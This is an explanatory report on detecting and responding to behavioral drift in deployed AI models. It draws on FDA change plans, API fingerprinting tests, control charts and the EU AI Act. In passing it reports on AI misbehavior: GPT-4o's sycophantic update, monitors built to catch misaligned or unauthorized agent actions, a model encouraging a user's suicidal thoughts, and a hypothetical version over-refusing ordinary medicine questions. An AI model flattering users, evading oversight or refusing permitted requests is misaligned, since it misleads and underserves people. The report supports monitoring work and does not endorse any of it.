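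FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for a plan with three parts. The first lists the planned changes and how each should affect performance. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, with pass criteria set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must stay within the device's intended use. The August 2025 version keeps the same three parts, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorized plans under all three of its main review routes.

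The guidance gives a hypothetical example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) within a stated margin of the original's. If the retrained version passes both tests, the manufacturer can release it and update the labeling.

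In a second scenario, the retrained software turns out to be able to predict instability before it begins. The plan did not mention prediction or include a way to test it, so the manufacturer has to apply for a new review before offering the feature, even though the change is an improvement and breaks no performance requirement.

A planned change also requires a new review if the manufacturer measures its results differently than it promised. In an example about ventilator settings, the plan covered the change, but the manufacturer had to judge the results against a different reference standard. For a language model, the equivalent would be replacing the scorer between the "before" and "after" measurements.

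The FDA's rules also guard against small changes adding up to a large one. Under the protocol, the manufacturer should compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. If a version fails its pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and leave the change out. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

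A similar rule applies to competitors. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version from before any planned changes. They can use a modified version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later review. This is like resetting a chart's baseline only after someone has formally accepted the accumulated changes.

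### Where the comparison weakens

These plans work best when a device does one job and has a measurable result. The maker of a device that detects misplaced feeding tubes, for example, can state its expected sensitivity in advance. A general-purpose model has no comparably defined set of uses. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that generative AI is difficult even within medicine because a tool may accept open-ended requests, do several tasks and respond differently to similar prompts. Its developer can list the intended changes but can't test everything that should stay the same.

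The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI medical devices either. Its August 2026 discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the record of these plans so far comes from narrower software.

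Many products also run on a model that another company controls. A hospital software firm can plan its own changes but may learn about an update to the underlying model only when it arrives. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring after release may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. The discussion paper also raises the possibility that a model's developer could submit a file about it to the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

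Nearly every measure may change at once with a new generation of a general-purpose model, so it hardly counts as a modification. The operator will need new limits for most charts, but should keep the old probes and results for comparison. Without them, inherited habits such as the goblin mentions will look normal from the first day.

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it, and departing from the plan may lead to legal action. An AI developer that writes its own list of expected changes and approves its own results has no such check, and it may have commercial reasons to release the update. It could at least have people outside the release team keep the list and judge the results.

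Learning agents are the hardest case because they change without a release for anyone to approve. The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. An operator could similarly let an agent learn freely until its behavior has moved a fixed distance from its anchor, and then require a person to review it. Slow drift would trigger a review once it reached that distance. But harmful changes within the limit would not trigger a review, and it is hard to know what distance would be safe with a measure as abstract as the one Helm and colleagues used.

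## Who monitors deployed models for drift today

A developer can see a model's live traffic, its release log and its weights. A customer who uses the model through an API sees only the responses to its own requests. Regulators mostly depend on what developers report. Developers therefore have by far the best view of drift, but most of the monitoring they describe in public is designed to find misbehavior.

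### Developers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring how models behave inside the company. The first layer reads the model's activations. The later layers are a model that reviews the behavior, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. The system is meant to detect misalignment and unauthorized agent behavior early enough for someone to step in. In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed a monitor with a similar purpose for its internal coding agents. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it checked each completed session for conflicts with the user's intent or with security and compliance rules.

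Both systems check individual sessions for misbehavior, so a harmless change in an agent's habits should not trigger an alarm. OpenAI could track alarms per thousand sessions over time, which would let it use a misbehavior monitor to detect drift in the behaviors it covers.

Another method comes closer to drift detection because it needs no written rule. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using reasoning models to find unforeseen failures in real conversations. The models look for signs that the assistant failed to help, including signs users give unknowingly. The method might still have had trouble detecting the sycophancy of GPT-4o in April 2025, because many users enjoyed the flattery.

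OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) accompanies six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the preceding six months. Reports of "unexpected" behavior could include drift, though the framework is voluntary.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, adversarial audits, and deployment simulation, a method Williams and colleagues developed that replays real conversations. Their study measured misbehavior rates in live ChatGPT traffic, which makes it the closest thing to a behavioral baseline that a developer has published. OpenAI therefore has the data for control charts, but the study used the rates to check forecasts, not to raise alarms.

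Anthropic promised continuous evaluation of its live systems after the 2025 bugs. Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have published results from such evaluations or a control chart of any deployed model's behavior. The lack of publication is weak evidence about what they do internally, because a company has little reason to show customers every fluctuation.

AWS tells customers to apply control charts, change-point detection and trend analysis to their own production data, and rates the risk of having no baseline as high. A customer who follows this advice can detect that a model has changed but usually can't look up why.

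### Changed behavior and lost ability

Outsiders have repeatedly put the same questions to commercial models since at least 2023, when *ChatLog* sent ChatGPT a fixed set of 1,000 three times a day. A better-known study that year, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the study's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

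The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days that the test had used only prime numbers. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite and so was nearly always right. Neither version was reliably working out the answer, and only the default guess had changed. In the code test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly, and the study had not checked whether the code inside was correct. They concluded that the study had shown a change in behavior (what the model does with a given prompt), not a loss of capability (what it is able to do).

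Their correction matters for interpreting an alarm, but the change itself still matters. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June, however good the code was. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar problems in a small manual comparison of Claude versions. Some versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Before switching to a new version, customers can test it on their own tasks and check that its output has the exact format they need.

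### Two tests of ChatGPT-5

Chen, Zaharia and Zou knew they were comparing different versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared results from a single API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, on two dates. In each conversation, another model played a user who was becoming absorbed in a conspiracy theory, a manic episode or a pseudoscientific idea over 20 turns. GPT-5 graded ChatGPT's replies for helpful behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for harmful ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

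On the same 14 opening prompts, harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior by about ten to one in August 2025, but by early October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August results came from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark whose setup Kirgis and colleagues largely reused for the October test. Differences in procedure might have contributed to the change, but they are unlikely to explain a complete reversal, because results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed between the same two tests.

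The change was an improvement, and customers could expect updates because the name included the word "latest". But the change made the August results a poor guide to the October model. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that such changes make safety testing "practically for naught". That goes too far, because their own ChatGPT-4o results stayed about the same. An auditor can deal with the problem by dating each result and repeating the test.

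Auditors also can't assume that API responses match what ordinary users get. OpenAI offered API versions of its chat models for evaluation, yet ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. A drift monitor that used only the API could flag changes that chat users never experienced, or miss changes that they did experience.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

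Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A provider can cut costs by storing the weights less precisely, which may change the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such changes that compares a set of answers from the provider's API with a set from a trusted reference copy of the model.

The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers match at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer match at 9. The estimated distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets of answers came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether 8 is surprisingly large, the tester can pool the two sets, split them at random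 many times, and recalculate the distance for each split.

The test detected deliberately altered models a median of 77.4% of the time, using about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues applied it in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) for four Llama models. It flagged 11 of them, when fewer than one would be expected by chance alone. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

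A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but sample answers suggest that it mainly gave less varied replies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on three unofficial resellers and flagged models at one of them as different from the originals. It warns that a pass applies only to the questions sampled.

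Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can only compare it with its own earlier answers. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) shows how quickly those answers can go out of date. With an identical setup, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low reasoning effort ranged from 71% to 87% on four dates about two weeks apart. Someone comparing a reseller's answers with official ones from last month could blame the reseller for a change in the official service. The paper avoids this by sending requests at both effort levels to the same service at the same time. This works for checking whether customers get the effort they pay for, but it cancels out any drift that affects both levels equally.

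Regular monitoring has to be cheap enough to keep running. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that costs about 14 cents a year for each endpoint. It sends the letter "x" once an hour and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also report the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates for that token, and the method compares their average over 24 hours with the average over the next 24.

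Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nearly all involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed any specific change. Two of those contacted did not reply. Two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

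The study found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of tracking, but a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year could plausibly have produced the same result. The alarm rule was strict, requiring a difference at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It also compared each day with the next, so it could miss a change spread over weeks.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, reported token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so the model starts giving one token every time. To find these prompts, the tester sends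 random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only output tokens, and it was practical on most of the 131 endpoints in the study.

These tests can detect changes far too small for a user to notice. Probability tracking picked up a single step of fine-tuning, but it cannot distinguish a new model from new server hardware. It is a cheap first check, and its creators recommend using it to trigger a fuller investigation. A customer still needs behavioral probes to find out whether refusals or code quality changed. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes that developers who rely on the same models run joint observatories to share the cost.

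### What pinning a version does and does not fix

Customers can often avoid planned updates by pinning, which means requesting a fixed version such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 instead of the latest one. Anthropic, for example, states that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Pinning removes one major cause of drift and lets customers choose when to test and adopt a new version, but it also preserves the old version's faults.

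A model's behavior can change even when its name is fixed, because faults such as Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 can change the answers without changing the weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from June and August under a Claude name that Anthropic documents as fixed. One component of the bias it measured had halved, while a related one had not changed at all. The model also differed in when it reasoned before answering. The paper recommends recording the date of each test and a few reference behaviors along with the model's name.

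Other reports of drift in pinned models are harder to assess. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o's August 2024 version to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. It found a strong effect on the agents in May 2026 and an effect of exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. It checked that the protocol and endpoint were the same, but a fault elsewhere in the experiment could also produce exactly zero every time. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests a silent infrastructure change because a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but an unchanged model could easily produce a single failure like that.

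Pinning also ends when the developer retires the version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeats an audit of whether models favor some company founders over others because of their sex, origin or university. Of the four models in the first round, only one was still available under the same name for the second. The audit sends that model the same prompts and repeats some within five weeks to measure how much its answers vary over a shorter period. Customers using the other three had to move to a different version and accept all its changes at once.

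### Security teams

Computer security teams use anomaly detectors, like those Axelsson compared, to flag activity such as an unusual sign-in with a correct password. They are now trying to apply the same approach to AI agents.

A survey published in November 2026 suggests that many security teams find it difficult to monitor AI agents for drift. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports that nearly half of the security professionals surveyed called their organizations not at all effective at setting and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five called them very or extremely effective. Few answers fell in between, which may mean that respondents had different ideas of what a baseline is. About half said they kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Abnormal AI, which sponsored the survey, sells behavioral security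 software and benefits if companies believe their monitoring is inadequate.

Agents are hard to monitor partly because their normal behavior depends on their task. An agent may use systems that the person who assigned the task never opens, and it may exist for only 30 seconds, too short to build up a history. Its baseline has to come from other agents with similar tasks and permissions, which is a form of case-mix adjustment. Security teams also look mainly for individual agents that behave unlike the rest. If a model update makes every agent slightly more reckless, comparing them with one another won't reveal the change, so the team will need a baseline from before the update.

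### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring providers of high-risk systems to watch for drift. Article 72 requires these providers, such as those whose systems screen job applicants, to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still complies with the Act. Article 15 requires the systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently, so a lasting fall in accuracy could itself be a compliance problem. The Act would not require a provider to correct a change in tone that left the system compliant, but the provider would still have to keep monitoring.

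A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition does not depend on how much the system's behavior changes. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment are not substantial modifications, much as under the FDA's change control plans.

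The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The rules don't require developers to report or correct drift alone, though drift may be evidence that a risk assessment is out of date.

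In the United States, NIST AI 800-4, a study by Rao and colleagues, describes the difficulties of monitoring deployed systems but imposes no duties. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, including what should trigger a closer assessment. The FDA said the request was not guidance and set no new expectations. Manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. A change in a device's behavior does not by itself require a report if the device still performs as intended and has harmed nobody.

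## What an alarm should set off

The law leaves most operators free to decide what to do when a model has drifted but broken no known rule. Xie's list of responses doesn't rank them, but they have a natural order of cost:

| Response | What it achieves | Cost if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data | Rules out a faulty sample or a new scorer | Minutes |
| Compare with the change log | Finds a release, prompt edit or outage at the right time | Minutes |
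| Reproduce the shift | Shows whether the same questions now get different answers | An hour or two, plus computing |
| Sample conversations | Shows what the change looks like to users | Hours of reading, and some loss of privacy |
| Hold a rollout | Keeps the change from reaching more users | Improvements arrive late |
| Restrict a feature | Stops the affected behavior | Some users lose a tool they rely on |
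| Roll back | Restores a known version | Everyone loses the update, and old faults may return |

The first four responses leave the product as it is, so an operator can use them freely. The last three affect users and need better evidence. With a missed change costing $30,000, a $300 investigation was worthwhile at about a 1% chance that the alarm was real, and a $300,000 rollback only at 91%. By the same formula, a two-day hold on a rollout that costs $10,000 is worthwhile at 10,000 / 40,000, or 25%. In the example with 200 charts, a new alarm has only about a 25% chance of being real. After a quick check removes most of the false alarms, about three quarters of those left are real, which is enough for a hold but not for a rollback.

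Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. Abbas and colleagues separate losses such as a mistaken refund from harms such as a severe clinical error, and they would cap the probability of severe harms instead of trading them against cost. They also count damage to everyone affected, including people the operator would never have to compensate. If the drift concerns medical advice, a rollback can therefore be justified well below 91%.

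### Stopping a release on unexplained drift

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence or "proxy measurements" of problems such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. A rise in how often a model agrees with people is one such proxy. It doesn't prove that the agreement is harmful, but under this policy it could be enough to stop a launch.

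Delaying a launch does little harm, because nobody depends on the new version yet and the old one still works. Once the new version is released, millions of people may encounter the problem before anyone confirms it. An unexplained change also shows that the developers don't fully understand what their training did. The misdirected reward behind the goblin mentions had already influenced another model by the time OpenAI traced it.

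Nearly every release shifts some measure, so a developer who stopped for every shift would release almost nothing. A policy of stopping can work only for changes that are missing from the list of expected changes and that appear again in a second test. Delaying an update also hurts people if it repairs a serious fault. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off were right, but we can't tell from one correct hunch how often such hunches are wrong.

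### Investigating without adjusting

Shewhart treated a point outside the limits as a reason to look for a cause. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who popularized Shewhart's methods, warned against correcting a process before finding one. In his seminars he used a funnel to show why. Someone drops marbles through it at a target on a table, and they scatter around the target even though the funnel stays still. Moving the funnel after every drop to offset the last miss, such as three centimeters left when a marble lands three centimeters to the right, makes the scatter worse.

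Let fₙ be the funnel's distance from the target on drop n, and eₙ a random error with an average of zero and variance σ². The marble lands at

xₙ = fₙ + eₙ

The person then moves the funnel by −xₙ, which puts it at

fₙ₊₁ = fₙ − xₙ = −eₙ

so the next marble lands at

xₙ₊₁ = eₙ₊₁ − eₙ

Each marble now misses the target by its own error minus the previous marble's error. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ², twice what the person would have got by leaving the funnel alone.

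If an operator edits the system prompt every morning to cancel the previous day's deviation in the refusal rate, the standard deviation of the daily rate rises from 0.44 to 0.62 percentage points. The rate then leaves its usual limits about once every 30 days instead of once every 370, and the extra alarms would lead to more edits. Cancelling only a fraction λ of each deviation gives a variance of 2σ²/(2 − λ), where σ² is the variance without any edits, so correcting by a fifth adds 11% to the variance.

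The argument assumes that the funnel starts out aimed correctly. If something has moved the process by a lasting amount δ, leaving it alone gives an average squared error of σ² + δ², while adjusting after every result still gives 2σ². Constant adjustment is therefore better than doing nothing when δ exceeds one standard deviation. A single correction based on the average of nine days at the new level is better than either, with an error of σ² + σ²/9. The operator should first establish that a lasting change has happened and how large it is, then correct once.

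A rollback is also less dangerous than the funnel experiment suggests, because it returns the model to a fixed version instead of compensating for the latest result. A needless rollback wastes money and loses improvements, but it doesn't add scatter to the model's behavior. A prompt edit that reduces refusals does compensate, and if whatever originally raised them later goes away, the model will refuse too little.

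Deming also tried aiming the funnel at wherever the last marble had landed. The errors then accumulate, so the variance after n drops is n times that of a single drop, and the marbles wander off the table. An operator who resets the baseline to match each new release runs a similar risk. After 25 releases, the typical distance from the original behavior would be five times the typical error of a single release.

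The weakness of Deming's advice is that investigations take time. Anthropic took about a month to find and fix its August 2025 routing error. If a change is hurting people and a good earlier version exists, the operator should restore that version before looking for the cause.

### Acting only on harmful drift

Many changes do no harm, and a needless alarm can delay a product and make it more expensive to run. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore argues that a monitor should ignore a change unless performance falls by more than an amount chosen in advance.

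In their test, the operator first picks a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Graded answers from before deployment give U, an upper bound on the model's usual loss. Each graded answer after deployment updates L, a lower bound on its current loss. The alarm goes off when

L > U + ε

where ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. The bounds allow for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. In one of their simulations, ε was 5 percentage points and the uncertainty from 1,000 graded examples added about 2.5. A model that got 10% of such examples wrong would trigger an alarm only once L had passed 17.5%.

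They also trained a network to read handwritten digits, then blurred the images, moved the digits or drew zigzags across them. All three changes are easy to see, and a detector of unusual inputs might flag them all. But only one, moving the digits, consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points, even though it looks like the mildest change to a person.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described the same problem in computer security in *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper on why machine learning had rarely worked for detecting network intrusions in practice. A detector can establish that a computer's traffic is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether someone is attacking it. Network traffic varies so much that unusual activity is common, and most of it is innocent. Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between a detector's result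 and its practical meaning. An AI operator who sees a rise in refusals also has to work out what it means in practice.

A test for harm still needs a baseline. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a newer method that measures degradation from conditions in which the model is "known to perform satisfactorily", so somebody must already have checked the model's performance under those conditions.

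The more serious objection is that harm often can't be measured until late. The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and for medical advice an expert has to supply them. Suppose the share of wrong doses doubles from 5% to 10% and doctors grade 50 answers a week. An ordinary three-sigma limit needs about 330 graded answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change, which takes nearly seven weeks. A program can count refusals the same day. Milder harm takes even longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of such a detector varies inversely with the increase in loss.

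A long good record can add to the delay. One version of the test tracks the average loss since deployment. If a model answers 10,000 questions with 10% errors and its error rate then jumps to 30%, the average needs another 3,333 answers just to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of them does, but false alarms will then eventually occur, as they do on a control chart.

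To measure harm, an operator has to know in advance what it looks like. If OpenAI had measured harm by thumbs-down ratings in April 2025, the sycophantic update might well have counted as harmless. Measured harm is good evidence for restricting or withdrawing a model, but an operator who waits for it before looking at the logs loses most of the benefit of monitoring drift.

### What followed hospital mortality alerts

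In English hospitals, an alarm can lead to an investigation before anyone has found wrongdoing. Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have used risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to monitor deaths from 122 kinds of illness and surgery. When deaths in one group stay too high, the researchers write to the hospital's chief executive. The letter gives the figures and lists possible explanations, including chance, poor data and case mix. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, gets a copy and may ask the hospital to investigate.

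*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined what happened after 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator pursued 154 of them. In 106 of those (69%), the hospital found care it could improve, such as late antibiotics or slow access to a senior doctor. In 38 (25%), it thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Errors in the recorded diagnoses were the only problem in 22 cases, and in 17 the hospital found nothing to improve.

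The study had no comparison group, so these figures support investigating less strongly than they seem to. Doctors who review patients' notes because of an alarm expect to find mistakes, and they might have found as many in a hospital that had received no letter. Earlier research that the study cites found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled. Eleven of the alerts led to an action plan although the hospital had found no fault with its care or its records. AI operators can expect a similar problem, since anyone who reads 100 conversations closely will find some poor answers. To tell whether those answers explain the alarm, the reader also needs 100 conversations from before the alarm, mixed with the later ones and unlabeled.

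In a second study, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) followed 172 alerts and estimated that the risk of death, relative to what the patients' condition predicted, dropped by 61% over the next nine months. But most of the fall came too early for the letters to have caused it, because a letter usually arrived about three months after the chart signaled. In the three months up to an alert, a hospital recorded on average 3.77 deaths a month in the affected group, against an expected 1.99. In the following three months it recorded 2.49, against 1.93, so the monthly excess had already shrunk from 1.78 deaths to 0.56.

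Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves and acted sooner. The other explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. An alarm goes off when figures are unusually high, and part of that excess is usually bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. The study estimates that chance alone could have produced about 49 of the 255 alerts in the period, or 19%.

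The same effect can make a useless fix to an AI model look successful. If the true refusal rate is a steady 4%, the measured rate averages about 5.4% on days when a false alarm occurs at the upper limit. An engineer who edits the system prompt after one of these alarms will probably see about 4% the next day and credit the edit. The hospital researchers couldn't easily rule this out, but an AI operator can apply the fix to only a random half of users. Luck and the news affect both halves alike, so a clear difference between them must come from the fix.

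### Correcting the model automatically

Software can also correct a model while it is answering, before anyone has investigated. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Assistant Axis* on "persona drift", in which a model slips out of its usual character as a helpful assistant. Persona drift can be confined to one conversation, so it is narrower than lasting behavioral drift, but the study provides the best evidence so far on what automatic correction does.

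Researchers recorded the activations of three open models acting as ordinary assistants and then playing up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. Subtracting the average activations for the roles from those for the assistant gives a direction they call the Assistant Axis. In simulated conversations about coding, the models' activations stayed near the assistant end of this axis. They moved well away from that end in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about whether the model was conscious.

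Their correction, activation capping, sets a minimum for the reading along this axis:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum reading. If τ is 10 and the reading h · v is 7, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the reading to 10. It leaves a reading of 12 unchanged.

Capping several layers at once cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used role play to draw out such answers. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the conversation was replayed with capping, the model identified those thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

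The cap also restrains departures that do no harm. A model's distance from the assistant's end was only moderately correlated with how often it then gave harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Playing an angel moved it about as far as playing a demon, though the demon was more dangerous. The cap that worked best was close to the assistant's average reading, much tighter than a three-sigma limit, so it probably acts on much ordinary variation. Lu and colleagues did not test leading commercial models or models that reason before answering, and programs simulated most of the users.

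A mistaken baseline is more serious when software acts on it than when it sets off an alarm, which would only waste someone's time. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the normal state of one of the same models, Qwen3-32B, in 31 languages. It was above the minimum set from English data only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would push the model away from its normal state even in routine conversations, and would push hardest in languages with little text online. Pushing the model toward the assistant's end reduced harmful answers in the nine languages where Yoo and colleagues tried it, so the effect might not be all bad, but they did not test what the English cap does to ordinary answers.

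Other corrections have side effects that would show up on an operator's charts, so correcting one drift may cause another. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that shifting one behavior through the activations significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs it tested, often by making answers longer or shorter. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), corrections meant to prevent misuse raised refusal rates on tests of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

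### Warning the model

A milder correction adds a reminder to the conversation when a monitor detects drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 simulated conversations. The content of the reminder mattered far more than its timing. Repeating the full persona description on a fixed schedule still let the behavior score fall 13.2 points, and repeating it only when the score crossed a drift threshold let it fall 12.9. When the same threshold triggered an instruction about the particular behavior that had slipped, the score fell 6.9 points and the later decline slowed by 87%.

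Results on deliberately risky requests are weaker. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool for coding assistants that compares each user's request with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. If the request is closer to the bad ones, the tool adds a warning that quotes them. It never reads the model's answers, so it can flag requests likely to lead to trouble but can't detect whether the model itself has changed.

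Wang gave 20 risky requests to six commercial models with and without the warning, and a seventh model scored the answers from 0 to 1:

| Behavior | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before acting | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| Refuses destructive actions | 0.848 | 0.822 |
| Refuses to write passwords into code | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| Refuses to invent past agreements | 0.800 | 0.871 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. It would not be significant after correcting for the four behaviors tested, which requires a p-value below about 0.0125. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score for refusing destructive actions fell by 0.145. Wang suggests that quoting a destructive command in the warning may make the model more likely to comply with it. The tool distinguished risky requests from others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but this did little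 to improve the models' subsequent behavior.

### A refusal alarm from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, the assistant that normally refuses 4% of its million daily requests refuses 120 of the 2,000 in one day's sample, above the chart's upper limit of 106.

The engineer on duty confirms that the sample is complete and reruns the scorer on some of last week's answers, which get the same labels as before. The chart adjusted for case mix signals too, so new kinds of request don't explain the rise. The change log shows that a new version went out to 20% of users two days earlier, and its list of expected changes says that refusals should stay the same. Splitting yesterday's sample by version takes a few minutes:

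| Version | Requests | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,600 | 64 | 4% |
| New | 400 | 56 | 14% |

At the old rate, the new version would have refused about 16 requests. The engineer first holds the rollout at 20%, because the new version is causing about 20,000 extra refusals a day and would cause 100,000 at full release. Nobody has shown that these refusals do harm, but the hold causes little disruption and the engineer can lift it that evening.

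In the afternoon, the team replays 1,000 stored conversations through both versions, and the difference appears again. The replay also shows which requests only the new version refuses, which the live count could not. Two people read all of these, about 100, mixed with the 40 or so that both versions refuse. Most of the new refusals concern ordinary doses of common medicines. The policy allows every one of these refusals, so the team still has no violation, but the person responsible for the policy never intended them.

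By the end of day one, the team is almost certain that the behavior has changed, so whether to roll back depends on how much harm the change is doing and how long it takes to find the cause. The team should roll back at once if the model is refusing people who need urgent help, for example after an overdose. It should also roll back if it can't find the cause within a limit set that morning, say 48 hours. The case for waiting is stronger if the update fixed something worse, such as wrong doses, because a rollback would bring that problem back. If the replay had shown no difference, the team would have had no grounds for a rollback.

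The next day, the team suspects a new line in the system prompt that asks for caution about health. They remove it for a random half of the new version's users. The refusal rate drops to 4% for that half and stays at 14% for the other, so the line is the cause. The team removes it for everyone and resumes the rollout.

The team can close the alarm once it has recorded the cause and the test, and the chart has stayed inside its limits. If the fix had failed completely and the overall rate were still 6%, each day would have about a 90% chance of triggering another alarm, so there would be only about a 1% chance of two quiet days in a row. A partial failure takes longer to rule out. The person responsible for the policy could also have ended the alarm by accepting the higher rate in writing, which would have started a new baseline alongside the original one.

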